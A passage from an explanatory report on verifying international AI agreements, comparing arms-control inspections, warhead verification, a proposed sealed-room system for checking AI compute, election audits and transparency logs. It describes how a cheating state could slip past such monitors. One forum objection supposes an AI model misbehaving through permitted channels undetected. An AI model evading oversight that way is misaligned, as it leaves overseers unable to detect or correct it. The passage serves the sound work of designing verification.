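where *S* is the most that B can offer A for complying, and *G* is how much better off A would be with the new weapon than without an agreement. Suppose *k* is 1, *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *G* is 60. The condition becomes 1 + 9*τ* ≥ 5, so B must detect at least 44% of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth 90 to A, B must detect 78%.

B can detect more cheating by inspecting more, but its inspectors will also see more of A's defences and other secrets. At some point B would gain more by attacking A, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. If B reaches that point when it can detect only 30% of attempts to cheat, no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections didn't reveal these secrets, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however tempting it was to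 cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to Saddam's palaces and security offices. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam feared inspections would help the United States overthrow him, while US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. This fear explains Iraq's later obstruction better than its earlier obstruction, when it was hiding weapons programmes.

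Negotiators can also ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In negotiations for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides settled for more limited inspections, and the United States devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

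The rivalries that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending a better inspection system could have prevented. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic political upheaval can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, so the trade-off is only part of the explanation.

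### Is the problem worse for AI?

An AI inspector might leave with a copy of state A's weights or remember a valuable training method. A nuclear inspector might also learn secrets, but can't take away an enrichment plant. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state can end its exposure by shutting inspectors out, but A can't take back weights or methods that state B has already copied. The weights lose value once A trains a better model, but B could still use the methods to train its own models.

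Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that monitoring must be more intrusive when a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that it reveals more information when the technology is deeply embedded in both the armed forces and the economy. AI has both problems. If one data centre served the public and the armed forces, inspectors searching for hidden training could also learn about military work, much as eavesdropping to find Iraq's weapons revealed how Saddam was protected.

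The risk of espionage depends on which of A's claims inspectors are checking. Counting chips for claim 3 mainly reveals the size and location of data centres, many of which satellites can already see. The commitment for claim 1 exposes even less. Judging A's safety case for claim 2, however, requires deep access to the company. An agreement on chip counts and model identity therefore seems more achievable than one that requires deep audits.

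### Inspectorates that lasted

International inspectors have nevertheless worked around valuable secrets for decades. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites since the 1960s. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, had verified the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles by July 2023, including those of the United States and Russia.

Both employ inspectors from many countries, so no single government supplies the whole team. A state can reject inspectors it suspects of spying, though it can abuse this right. In 2023 Iran barred about a third of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. Secrecy rules limit what inspectors may pass on. Blix noted that the IAEA's agreements with states require it to keep their information confidential, whereas UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to the Security Council.

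Under "managed access", the host can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers, but must try to show in some other way that it is not hiding anything banned. Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant to protect their design. After a dispute in 2004, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let it check the uranium without seeing the centrifuges. Inspectors could similarly check the chips and cables in a data centre while the weights stay encrypted.

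This record is only partly reassuring. The OPCW's rules allow inspections at short notice when one state accuses another of cheating, but no state has ever requested one. The United States and China would be the main countries inspected under an AI agreement, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them or the other three nuclear powers it recognises to accept IAEA inspections. The agency inspects only the sites they offer. The American and Russian chemical weapons that the OPCW inspected were mostly old stocks awaiting destruction, while A's models would be among its most valuable assets.

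Inspectorates also face espionage and political pressure. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked nearby. In 2002 a US campaign led member states to dismiss the OPCW's head, José Bustani. The United States accused him of mismanagement, but he said he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the organisation. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful.

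### What a proof would change

If A produces a zero-knowledge proof on its own machines, B can check A's claim without sending anyone who could be a spy. Nobody can hold back part of the result, as UNSCOM suspected the NSA of doing, and dismissing the head of an agency can't make a false claim's proof valid. But tying the proof to particular machines may require traffic recorders or electrical sensors inside A's data centre. Like UNSCOM's cameras, these devices could contain hidden transmitters, so A would want to take apart a random sample from each batch.

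Cryptographic proofs can't reveal undeclared data centres, so an international agency searching for them would probably have to ask governments for intelligence, as UNSCOM did for its weapons inspections in Iraq. Proofs also can't protect a declared data centre from attack.

If A stopped sending proofs, as Iran stopped admitting inspectors to its damaged sites, B would notice the first missed deadline but could not tell whether A was cheating or feared an attack. The agreement could specify a penalty for missed proofs, but other states would have to be willing to impose it. In June 2026, after inspectors had gone a year without access to the damaged sites, the IAEA's board demanded that Iran cooperate but did not refer it to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026).

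## Can rival states check each other without a neutral auditor?

State A and State B could leave out the international agency and check each other directly. Each would rely only on its own people and devices, and a result would count only if both sides reached it. Security engineers call this distributed trust. Neither side could forge a result, although either could block one, and the two states wouldn't need to find an inspector they both consider neutral. But each would need its own experts and equipment, and would have to let its rival's experts and equipment into its buildings.

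### Inspectors from the other side

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other without a neutral auditor under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the two countries declared 164 facilities, and inspectors visited every one within 90 days to check the figures. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country could at first make 20 short-notice inspections a year, a limit that fell in stages to ten. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at one factory. American inspectors were stationed at Votkinsk in Russia, where the Soviet Union had assembled its SS-20 missiles, and Soviet inspectors at Magna in Utah.

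The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, after 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, but the ban had no end date. When the United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the treaty no longer gave either side the right to inspect the other. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

American monitoring at Votkinsk continued after 2001 under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Before that treaty took effect, the two sides showed each other their bombers and missiles. The Federation of American Scientists lists four American exhibitions and nine Soviet ones.

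START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Its successor, New START, in force from 2011, counted the warheads actually on the missiles. Inspectors chose one missile at short notice, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, but inspectors had to be able to count them. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, and both made all 18 in 2011, according to *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By February 2023 the two sides had made 328 inspections in total, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

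The United States and Russia halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. When the United States announced a visit in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection the next day, arguing that American travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The United States denied this. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States responded by withholding its own data.

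Without inspections, American officials could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia later offered to keep to the limits for one more year, without verification, but the United States did not respond. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

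Two hostile states inspected each other's nuclear forces for most of three decades. But each side's access depended on the other's goodwill, and no separate agency could continue the inspections when relations broke down.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil combined mutual inspection with a neutral agency. Both had built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It carries out around a hundred inspections a year, sending inspectors borrowed from each country to sites in the other.

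The IAEA inspects the same sites under another agreement, in force since 1994. The two agencies coordinate their visits and share some equipment, but each draws its own conclusions. If the neighbours quarrelled, the IAEA would still have the right to inspect both.

ABACC has lasted more than three decades, but A and B would start from a worse position. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to hide, and their presidents had been visiting each other's nuclear plants since 1987, four years before the agency existed.

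### A box that neither side can trust

The covers on New START's missiles worked because inspectors only had to count. If a treaty required A to dismantle warheads, B would also have to check that each object was a real warhead, but the radiation measurements that show this would also reveal its design.

Since around 1990, researchers have tried to solve this problem with information barriers, which measure the radiation inside a closed system, compare it with agreed criteria, and show inspectors only a green or red light. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes two American examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware for a single task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together on such systems from 1996 to 2002, but no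 treaty has used one to inspect warheads.

A worries that the box will record or transmit the design, while B worries that it will show green whatever it measures. B would like to take the box apart after the measurement, but A can't allow this because the electronics may still hold secrets. They could build many identical boxes and let B choose at random which one to use and which to take home. This would probably catch A if it had rigged some of the boxes, but not if all of them contained a flaw that B's laboratory couldn't find.

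Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can build such a flaw into a chip by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without adding a part or altering the layout. The change would probably not be visible even under an electron microscope. A reader of *A system overview* objected that statistical tests of the chip's output would expose this trick. But B would need a test for every trick A might have invented.

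Kütt and Glaser (2019) built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. They chose it because its designers could hardly have planned to sabotage a warhead inspection decades later, and because it has only a few thousand transistors, compared with tens of billions in a modern AI chip. According to *A system overview*, three decades of work have produced no mutually trusted electronics beyond extremely minimal chips.

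### Comparing warheads without a computer

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare warheads without trusted electronics. Suppose state B already accepts one of state A's warheads as genuine, perhaps because B's inspectors picked it from a deployed missile. A wants to show that a second object is identical to it without revealing what is inside either.

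A machine sends neutrons through each object towards a grid of detectors. Dense material stops more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, A secretly preloads each detector with a count that will bring the total to the same number everywhere, say 5,000. Where A expects 1,000 neutrons to get through, it preloads 4,000. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up near 5,000 and B sees a blank picture.

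Neutron counts vary randomly, and larger counts vary more, so the variation could also reveal something about the object. A therefore gives the preloaded counts the same kind of randomness. The total then varies by about √5,000, or 71, as a single count of 5,000 would, no matter how many of the neutrons came through the object.

If A presents a fake that lets through 1,300 neutrons at a point where the real warhead lets through 1,000, the detector there shows about 5,300. That exceeds the target of 5,000 by more than four times the normal variation. A could hide the difference by preloading the detector with 3,700 instead. But A has to prepare two sets of detectors, and B decides at random which set goes behind which object. Behind the genuine warhead, the altered set would show 4,700. A therefore has an even chance of being caught in each round, and one chance in 32 of going undetected for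 five rounds.

The detectors can be tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, which neutrons turn into visible bubbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method with steel and aluminium cubes, and it distinguished between different arrangements without revealing them.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested a related method that can also tell isotopes apart. They sent high-energy photons through mock warheads and onto a foil containing isotopes in amounts unknown to the inspector. The detectors recorded only the combined effect of the object and the foil, so the design was hidden before the signal reached the electronics. The method could distinguish the "genuine" mock warheads from the fakes.

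Nobody has yet published a test on a real warhead. The comparison shows only that two objects match, so B still needs a reason to believe the first is genuine. If A's staff place a genuine warhead slightly crooked, the picture will not be blank and may reveal part of the design.

### Tracing one request

Inspectors can use neutrons to compare two warheads, but they need a computer to check what an AI model did. In June 2026 Naci Cankaya, of the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a system for this in *A system overview*. Each side would bring its own computer, much as American and Soviet scientists brought their own instruments to each other's nuclear tests in 1988. The proposal is a working draft, and nobody has built the full system.

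It starts with the devices from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which hash all traffic entering or leaving the monitored machines. One user's request would pass through the system as follows:

1. The question enters a group of, say, a few hundred AI chips, and the answer leaves by the same cable. B's network tap hashes the traffic in slices, without knowing where the question begins or what else is in the slice.
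2. The tap sends out the hashes. A receives a copy and recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. A and B each note when a hash arrives, because a timestamp from the tap could contain a hidden message.
3. A stores the traffic and writes a list of what it contains, for example that certain hashes cover the answer to request 52.
4. Later, B picks one of these hashes at random and sends its choice to a sealed room in A's data centre.
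5. A supplies the traffic, the model and the logged details needed for an exact re-run.
6. In the room, each side's computer checks the traffic against the hash, reassembles the question and answer, and runs the model again.
7. Each computer decides whether the declared model produced the answer and whether the agreement allowed this use.
8. If the computers agree that all is well, the room releases only the hash that B picked. If they agree on a violation, it can also release the hashes of the suspicious data.

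If A cannot supply traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer when it is run again, A may have cheated or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the two computers disagree, no verdict is released and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

### Glass between the computers

B's computer in the sealed room has had access to A's weights and customer data, so A must control everything that leaves. B must know that A has not changed the verdict. Cankaya relies on optical parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. A splitter, for instance, can be made of fused glass fibres, which an inspector can check under a microscope. A one-way link has a laser only at the sending end and a receiver only at the other.

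The outgoing verdict passes through a relay that A controls. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and then into new light, which it sends at a time that B's computer can't choose. This removes any message hidden in the light's colour or timing. A splitter returns a copy to B's computer, which checks that A passed on the verdict unchanged.

B's computer could still leak information by reporting false faults. Each audit can reveal one bit, depending on whether the computer reports a fault. A and B would have to limit the number of faults, but B could program its computer to encode information in which audits fail. Even ten faults in 1,000 audits could carry about 78 bits, enough for a short secret about how A trained the model.

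Running a large model takes powerful chips, which B may not be able to make. Cankaya therefore divides B's computer into a simple controller that B builds and a fast commercial AI chip that B doesn't trust. The controller gives the chip the question and the model but not the answer A recorded, so the chip can't copy it. However, a sabotaged chip that secretly held A's undeclared model could run that model instead and produce the matching answer. To prevent this, B would have to choose chips that A could not have tampered with and make sure their memory was empty.

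The draft recommends at least three computers, with the third trusted by another party. This brings back a neutral participant, but it cannot release a verdict by itself. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that the system can meet these targets.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that proving a useful random sample with zkLLM would use only about 100 of a data centre's 200,000 GPUs for a 13-billion-weight model and about 1,000 for a model a hundred times larger.

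*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system in which, again, neither side has to trust the other's hardware. A must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room there is in the output to hide results from undeclared work.

### A cheater who must stay hidden

A determined government could probably defeat any one of these devices. Cankaya assumes, however, that A wants to cheat without being noticed. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such a party a covert adversary. Cheating does not pay if

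probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If A would lose three times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, B needs only a little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it to deter it. B can also combine weak checks. If A has a 10% chance of being caught each month, it has a 72% chance of being caught within a year.

But the penalty for being caught depends on what B and other states are willing to do. Russia openly refused New START inspections, and the United States responded mainly by withholding data. If A expected a secret AI project to give it a decisive advantage over B, it might accept any likely penalty.

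B also has to tell cheating from accidents. A mismatch might mean that A used another model, that a stray particle flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or that the checking software had a bug. If B excuses too many mismatches, A can pass off its cheating as malfunctions, but if B treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse.

Suppose B makes 3,000 checks a day and honest faults affect one record in 10,000. B will see about 110 mismatches a year, give or take ten. If A also cheats on one record in 10,000, the total doubles and B will notice. If A cheats on only one in 100,000, the cheating adds about 11 mismatches a year, which B could easily take for chance. A would still gain about ten million undeclared tokens a day if it processes a trillion. A could hide more by causing extra faults while the two sides were measuring the normal fault rate.

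Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on how to investigate alarms. A would reveal more at each stage until the cause is clear. The draft leaves the details of this procedure open.

### Objections on the forum

Cankaya posted the draft on the online forum LessWrong and asked readers to find its mistakes. One reader warned that developers would have to freeze their software. Cankaya replied that common inference programs already give repeatable results. The reader conceded the point for inference but still thought training was much harder.

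The same reader pressed another reader's objection about false alarms. The computers in the sealed room may need an AI model to interpret conversations and decide whether a use is forbidden, and such a model will sometimes flag an innocent user. A could keep its cheating below the usual rate of false alarms and let B get used to ignoring them. Another reader noted that the design treats only people as adversaries. If an AI model misbehaved through permitted channels, its traffic would match the hashes and re-run correctly, and the threat of getting caught might not deter it. Cankaya's replies addressed neither point.

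Another question was whether A could still train one model across several data centres, since B could hardly secure every cable between them. Cankaya suggested treating each site separately and recording traffic on randomly chosen fibres, but expected future data centres to be large enough to make this unnecessary. Another objection was that A could use chips in a building B did not know about. Cankaya agreed that B must be able to track chips and said the solutions were more political than technical.

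### Who is left out

Requiring agreement works well when there is only one right answer. Two untampered computers running the same model under the same conditions should produce identical text. But two AI inspectors from different countries may disagree about whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack, and every such disagreement blocks a verdict. A and B could use the same inspector model, but its mistakes would then affect both inspections.

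The design also excludes states without the necessary technology. Cankaya says a state should never trust a chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. The controllers could use fairly simple chips, but most countries do not make any. A state that makes none would have to borrow a computer from an ally, which would then become its trusted intermediary.

Other countries would also have to take A and B's word for the result. If both wanted to hide a military project from them, they could set up their computers to give a false verdict. IAEA inspectors guard against this kind of collusion in Argentina and Brazil, and an agreement between A and B would need a similar outside check before other states could rely on it.

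## What do elections show about mathematical proof, observers and sample audits?

Any check that A and B ran on each other would also have to convince outsiders who can't see the evidence. Election organisers face the same problem, because they have to convince the electorate that the result is correct while keeping every ballot secret (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, 2017). They have tried mathematical proofs, sample audits and human observers, sometimes in the same election.

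### Counting votes without opening them

In end-to-end verifiable voting, voters can check that the system recorded their own votes correctly, and anyone can check the total. *Helios* (Adida, 2008) presented the first publicly available web version. ElectionGuard, a set of free tools that Microsoft began developing in 2018, adds similar checks to ordinary voting machines. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tools have been used in public elections in five US states.

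ElectionGuard adds up encrypted votes and decrypts only the total. Before the election, several key-holders called guardians jointly create a secret key *s* and publish *K* = *g*ˢ, where *g* is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To encrypt a vote *v*, which is 1 for a candidate and 0 otherwise, the machine picks a random number *r* and computes *g*ʳ and *K*ʳ⁺ᵛ. Multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the product of all the encrypted votes is an encryption of their sum.

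Here is an example with three voters, the prime 23, *g* = 2, *s* = 3 and *K* = 8:

| Voter | Vote | Random number | First part, 2ʳ | Second part, 8ʳ⁺ᵛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Product | | | 12 | 8 |

The guardians raise the first product to the power of *s*, which gives 12³ = 3 modulo 23. They then divide the second product, 8, by 3. The answer is 18, because 3 × 18 = 54, which is 8 modulo 23. Since 8² is also 18 modulo 23, the candidate received two votes. In a real election, each guardian holds only a share of *s*, and nobody puts the shares together.

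The guardians also publish a zero-knowledge proof that they used the right key. Each ballot comes with a proof that its votes are within the permitted range, because a rigged machine could otherwise encrypt 50 votes on one ballot. According to Benaloh and colleagues, the guardians and the election administrator could not fake the evidence for a tally even if they all worked together.

### The voter's test

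The tally proof starts from the encrypted votes, so it can't show that the machine encrypted what the voter chose. Voters have to test this themselves. The machine encrypts a voter's choices and prints a confirmation code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot. The voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it only after the code is printed. After a challenge, the organisers reveal what the machine encrypted, and the voter starts again with a new ballot. After the election, the organisers publish all the encrypted ballots, and voters can look for their codes on the list.

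*End-to-end verifiability* (2015) stresses that the machine must not be able to predict which ballots voters will challenge. Benaloh and colleagues mention organisers using ElectionGuard who missed this point and wanted voters to announce a challenge in advance, or wanted to drop the test altogether.

The test also works only if enough voters use it. In ElectionGuard's first public election, in Fulton, Wisconsin, in 2020, voters cast 398 ballots and challenged four. At that rate of about 1%, if a machine had altered eight ballots, there would have been a 92% chance that none of them would be challenged. If a machine altered 1,000 ballots in a larger election, voters would almost certainly challenge at least one of them. But the voter must then notice the change. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers ran in 2019, machines changed one vote on every printed ballot, and only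 6.6% of participants told a poll worker. A complaint may also be mistaken or dishonest, and the published record can't show what the voter chose.

Fulton also had paper ballots. A hand count differed from ElectionGuard's total by one vote until a recount found that someone had put a ballot in the wrong pile.

### Who must still be trusted

The guardians can't change the result, but enough of them acting together could decrypt individual votes. They are supposed to be independent of the organisers, but Benaloh and colleagues admit that in practice guardians have so far "essentially blindly follow[ed] instructions" from the organisers, on hardware and software the organisers supplied.

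The voting device also has access to each vote before encrypting it and could leak it. Online voting adds the risk that somebody watches the voter and coerces them. Adida gave Helios a "Coerce Me!" button, which prepares an email proving how the user voted, to make clear that the system doesn't protect against coercion. He recommended Helios for clubs and student governments rather than high-stakes public elections.

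Finally, ElectionGuard shows how many ballots are in the count but not whether eligible people cast them. Observers can compare that number with a public list of those who voted. If the list is secret, it is very hard to rule out that insiders added ballots.

### The lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers with Helios. In 2025 it divided the decryption key among three trustees and required all three to take part, so that no two could secretly open votes. One trustee lost his share, so nobody could decrypt the result. IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December. The trustee resigned from the role, and the association decided to require only two of the three shares in future.

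Heise online's *WTF* described the new rule as a slight weakening of security, since two dishonest trustees can now read individual votes. But the rule also makes another lost election much less likely. Suppose each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing a share. The count then has a 5.9% chance of failing if it needs all three shares, but only a 0.12% chance if it needs two. If each trustee also has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that enough are corrupt to read individual votes rises from 0.0008% to 0.12%.

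The mathematics worked as designed, and the public election page showed which trustee had not supplied a share. The association had used Helios successfully before, including in the 645-vote election reported by IACR (2022). A and B would face a harder problem, because a state that expected a bad result could lose its key on purpose. Their agreement would have to treat a lost key as a failed check, or require that someone both sides accept hold a spare share.

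### Checking a sample of the paper

A risk-limiting audit relies on paper ballots instead of encryption. After machines count the ballots, auditors examine a random sample by hand. They continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or until they have counted every ballot, in which case the hand count replaces the machine count. As Stark (2023) defines it, such an audit never changes a correct outcome, and its risk limit, *α*, is the largest chance that it will fail to correct a wrong one. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at most a one in 20 chance of standing.

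The most efficient type is the ballot-comparison audit, in which auditors compare the machine's record of each sampled ballot with the paper. Suppose 100,000 people voted and the machines reported 51,000 votes to 49,000, a margin *m* of 2%. If the reported winner did not win, the records must have overstated the margin by at least 2,000 votes. A single wrong record can overstate it by at most two, by turning a vote for the loser into one for the winner. So at least 1,000 records, or *m*/2 of the total, must be wrong. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ballots include none with a wrong record is at most (1 − *m*/2)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299.

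The usual method, which Lindeman and Stark explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (2012), adds a small safety factor *γ*, typically about 1.039. If the auditors find no discrepancy, they need

*n* = ln *α* / ln(1 − *m*/(2*γ*)) = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.02/2.078) ≈ 310 ballots

The safety factor lets the audit continue after an error. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner but the paper is blank, the auditors must check about 68 more ballots. If the paper shows a vote for the loser, they must check about 340 more. Without the safety factor, one error of the second kind would force a full hand count.

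As with samples of AI records, the total number of ballots hardly matters, so 310 ballots would also be enough for an election with ten million voters. The sample size depends mainly on the margin of victory. Auditors need 61 ballots for a 10% margin and about 6,200 for a 0.1% margin. A tie requires a full count.

The number of ballot cards auditors must check also depends on the quality of the records. To audit all 181 contests in Orange County, California, in 2020 at a 5% risk limit, auditors would have needed to check about 20,100 of the 3.1 million cards, provided they knew which contests were on which card. Without this information, they would have had to count every card by hand. In Georgia's 2022 audit, workers counted more than 231,000 cards, while Stark calculates that his newer method would have required about 1,300.

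The machine records must be final before anyone knows the sample. Colorado's officials choose the sample by rolling ten-sided dice in public. But publishing the records can endanger ballot secrecy, because a vote buyer can tell voters to mark minor contests in an unusual pattern and then look for that pattern. Inyo County, California, avoided this in 2020 by publishing ballots encrypted with ElectionGuard and decrypting only the ones in the sample.

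All these calculations assume that the paper ballots are genuine. If someone swaps them before the audit, the auditors may confirm the wrong winner. Fryklund's guide for election observers lists paper ballots and a complete chain of custody among the requirements. Officials also need a log of where and how they have stored the ballots, which IFES's *Risk-Limiting Audits* (2021) calls a ballot manifest. *MERGE* (2024), a design for people voting far from home, uses ElectionGuard but still relies on the paper record.

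### What observers see

Observers can detect abuses that neither proofs nor sample audits can show, such as officials turning eligible people away, an employer threatening workers, or the police breaking up opposition rallies. They do this by interviewing voters and parties, checking the electoral register, and watching polling stations.

Observers can also deter cheating or push it elsewhere. For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln sent observers to randomly chosen voter registration centres in Ghana. Registration grew less at those centres, which suggests that the observers prevented some false entries. But parties appear to have moved some of the false registration to nearby centres without observers.

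Observers can miss problems that happen inside computers. In August 2017, international observers largely praised the voting in Kenya's presidential election. Three weeks later, the country's Supreme Court annulled the election because of irregularities, especially in how officials had transmitted the results. The electoral commission had not given the full access to its servers that the court had ordered.

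In Bolivia in 2019, critics accused observers of the opposite mistake. The Organization of American States (OAS) questioned a late rise in President Evo Morales's lead after an interruption in the preliminary count. Protests grew, the army's commander urged Morales to resign, and he did. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez later found that the pattern of late votes could be explained without fraud, and that a statistical jump in the OAS's analysis came from a faulty method. The OAS stood by its conclusions, which also rested on other evidence, including forged signatures on tally sheets. A proof that officials had added up the tally sheets correctly would not have settled this dispute, which was about how to interpret the evidence.

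### Germany's rule for ordinary citizens

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million eligible voters in five states used machines from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only electronically. When the public asked for the test reports, the interior ministry refused, citing the manufacturer's trade secrets.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* found this use of the machines unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court noted that one software error can affect every machine, and that a second count from the same electronic memory can't show whether the machine stored the votes correctly. It let the 2005 result stand because there was no sign that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated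 them.

The judges did not accept official testing, seals or published source code as a substitute for a check by citizens. They also found it insufficient that officials could compare each machine with an approved sample, which is close to what remote attestation does for an AI server. The court accepted paper records that voters can inspect, and left open whether other technical methods might also qualify. On the day of the ruling, KIT's *Bingo Voting Increases Security of Voting Machines* (2009) offered a verifiable voting scheme as an answer. A citizen could check a receipt in such a scheme, but would probably need an expert to explain why the receipt proves anything.

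The ruling rests on Germany's democratic constitution and would not bind an agreement between A and B. Their governments also employ experts, although leaders might not believe them. The ruling sets a much higher standard than most AI proposals try to meet.

### From ballots to AI records

Most parts of these methods have a counterpart in AI verification, but none carries over completely:

| In an election | In a check of A's AI systems | Where the comparison breaks down |
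|---|---|---|
| The machine encrypts a ballot before it knows whether the voter will challenge it | A commits to its records before B picks a sample | A voter knows the right answer, but B needs a proof or a re-run to find it |
| Voters can look for their ballots on a public list | Users could look for their requests in A's records | A hidden training run has no user who would miss it |
| Officials compare the number of ballots with the number of voters | B compares declared work with what A's chips could have done | Officials can count voters exactly, but B can only estimate computing capacity |
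| The margin determines how many errors would change the winner | The agreement sets how much undeclared work B will tolerate | Even a tiny share of A's computing could be enough for a serious violation |
| A full hand count can correct the result | B can re-run all the recorded work | Finding a forbidden training run does not make A forget what it learned |
| Observers look for intimidation and exclusion | Auditors interview staff and look for pressure on them | Election observers can talk to the public, but A's employees are bound by secrecy |

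The most important difference is that AI systems produce nothing like a paper ballot. A voter can read a paper ballot before it goes into the box, and the software that counts it can't change it. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest calls a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected software fault can't cause an undetectable change in the result. A's logs don't meet this standard, because A's own software writes them. If B sampled only these logs, it would be in the same position as the German officials who could only reread the machine's memory.

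A and B would therefore have to create an independent record while the machines are running. The network taps that hash a data centre's traffic come closest to this, because A's software can't alter a hash once B has it. But a user can't check a hash by reading it, as a voter can check a paper ballot, so engineers from both sides would have to test the taps.

B could also use the voters' test. Its staff could pose as ordinary customers, save the answers they get and later demand proofs that the filed model produced them. A would then have to serve the filed model to every customer who might be a tester. This would support claim 1, as long as A could not recognise B's accounts. It would not help with claim 3, because a hidden training run has no customers.

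## How much can public append-only logs do?

A public list of encrypted ballots convinces voters only if they all see the same list and nobody can secretly edit it. A transparency log is a public record designed to meet both conditions. Its operator can add entries, but people who check the log would notice if an old entry changed or disappeared. State A could record its model fingerprints, test results and daily records in such a log at very little cost.

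### One hash for a million entries

Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* explains the usual design, a Merkle tree. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry to get *h*₁ to *h*₈. It hashes these in pairs, so that *h*₁₂ = H(*h*₁, *h*₂), then hashes the results in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈. Hashing those two together gives the root, which depends on every entry. The operator signs the root, and anyone who keeps a copy can later check the log without downloading it.

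| What the operator proves | Hashes it supplies | What the checker computes |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 3 is in the log | *h*₄, *h*₁₂, *h*₅₆₇₈ | *h*₃ from the entry itself, then *h*₃₄, *h*₁₂₃₄ and the root |
| The log has only grown since it had six entries | *h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈ | The old root from *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆, then the new root from all three |

If the operator had altered entry 3, its hash would no longer lead to the signed root. If the operator had altered any of the first six entries after signing the old root, it could not find hashes that produced both roots.

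Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, a proof for a log of a million entries takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

### Catching false certificates

The best evidence on how logs work in practice comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to the bank's web address. Browsers trust several hundred of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any address.

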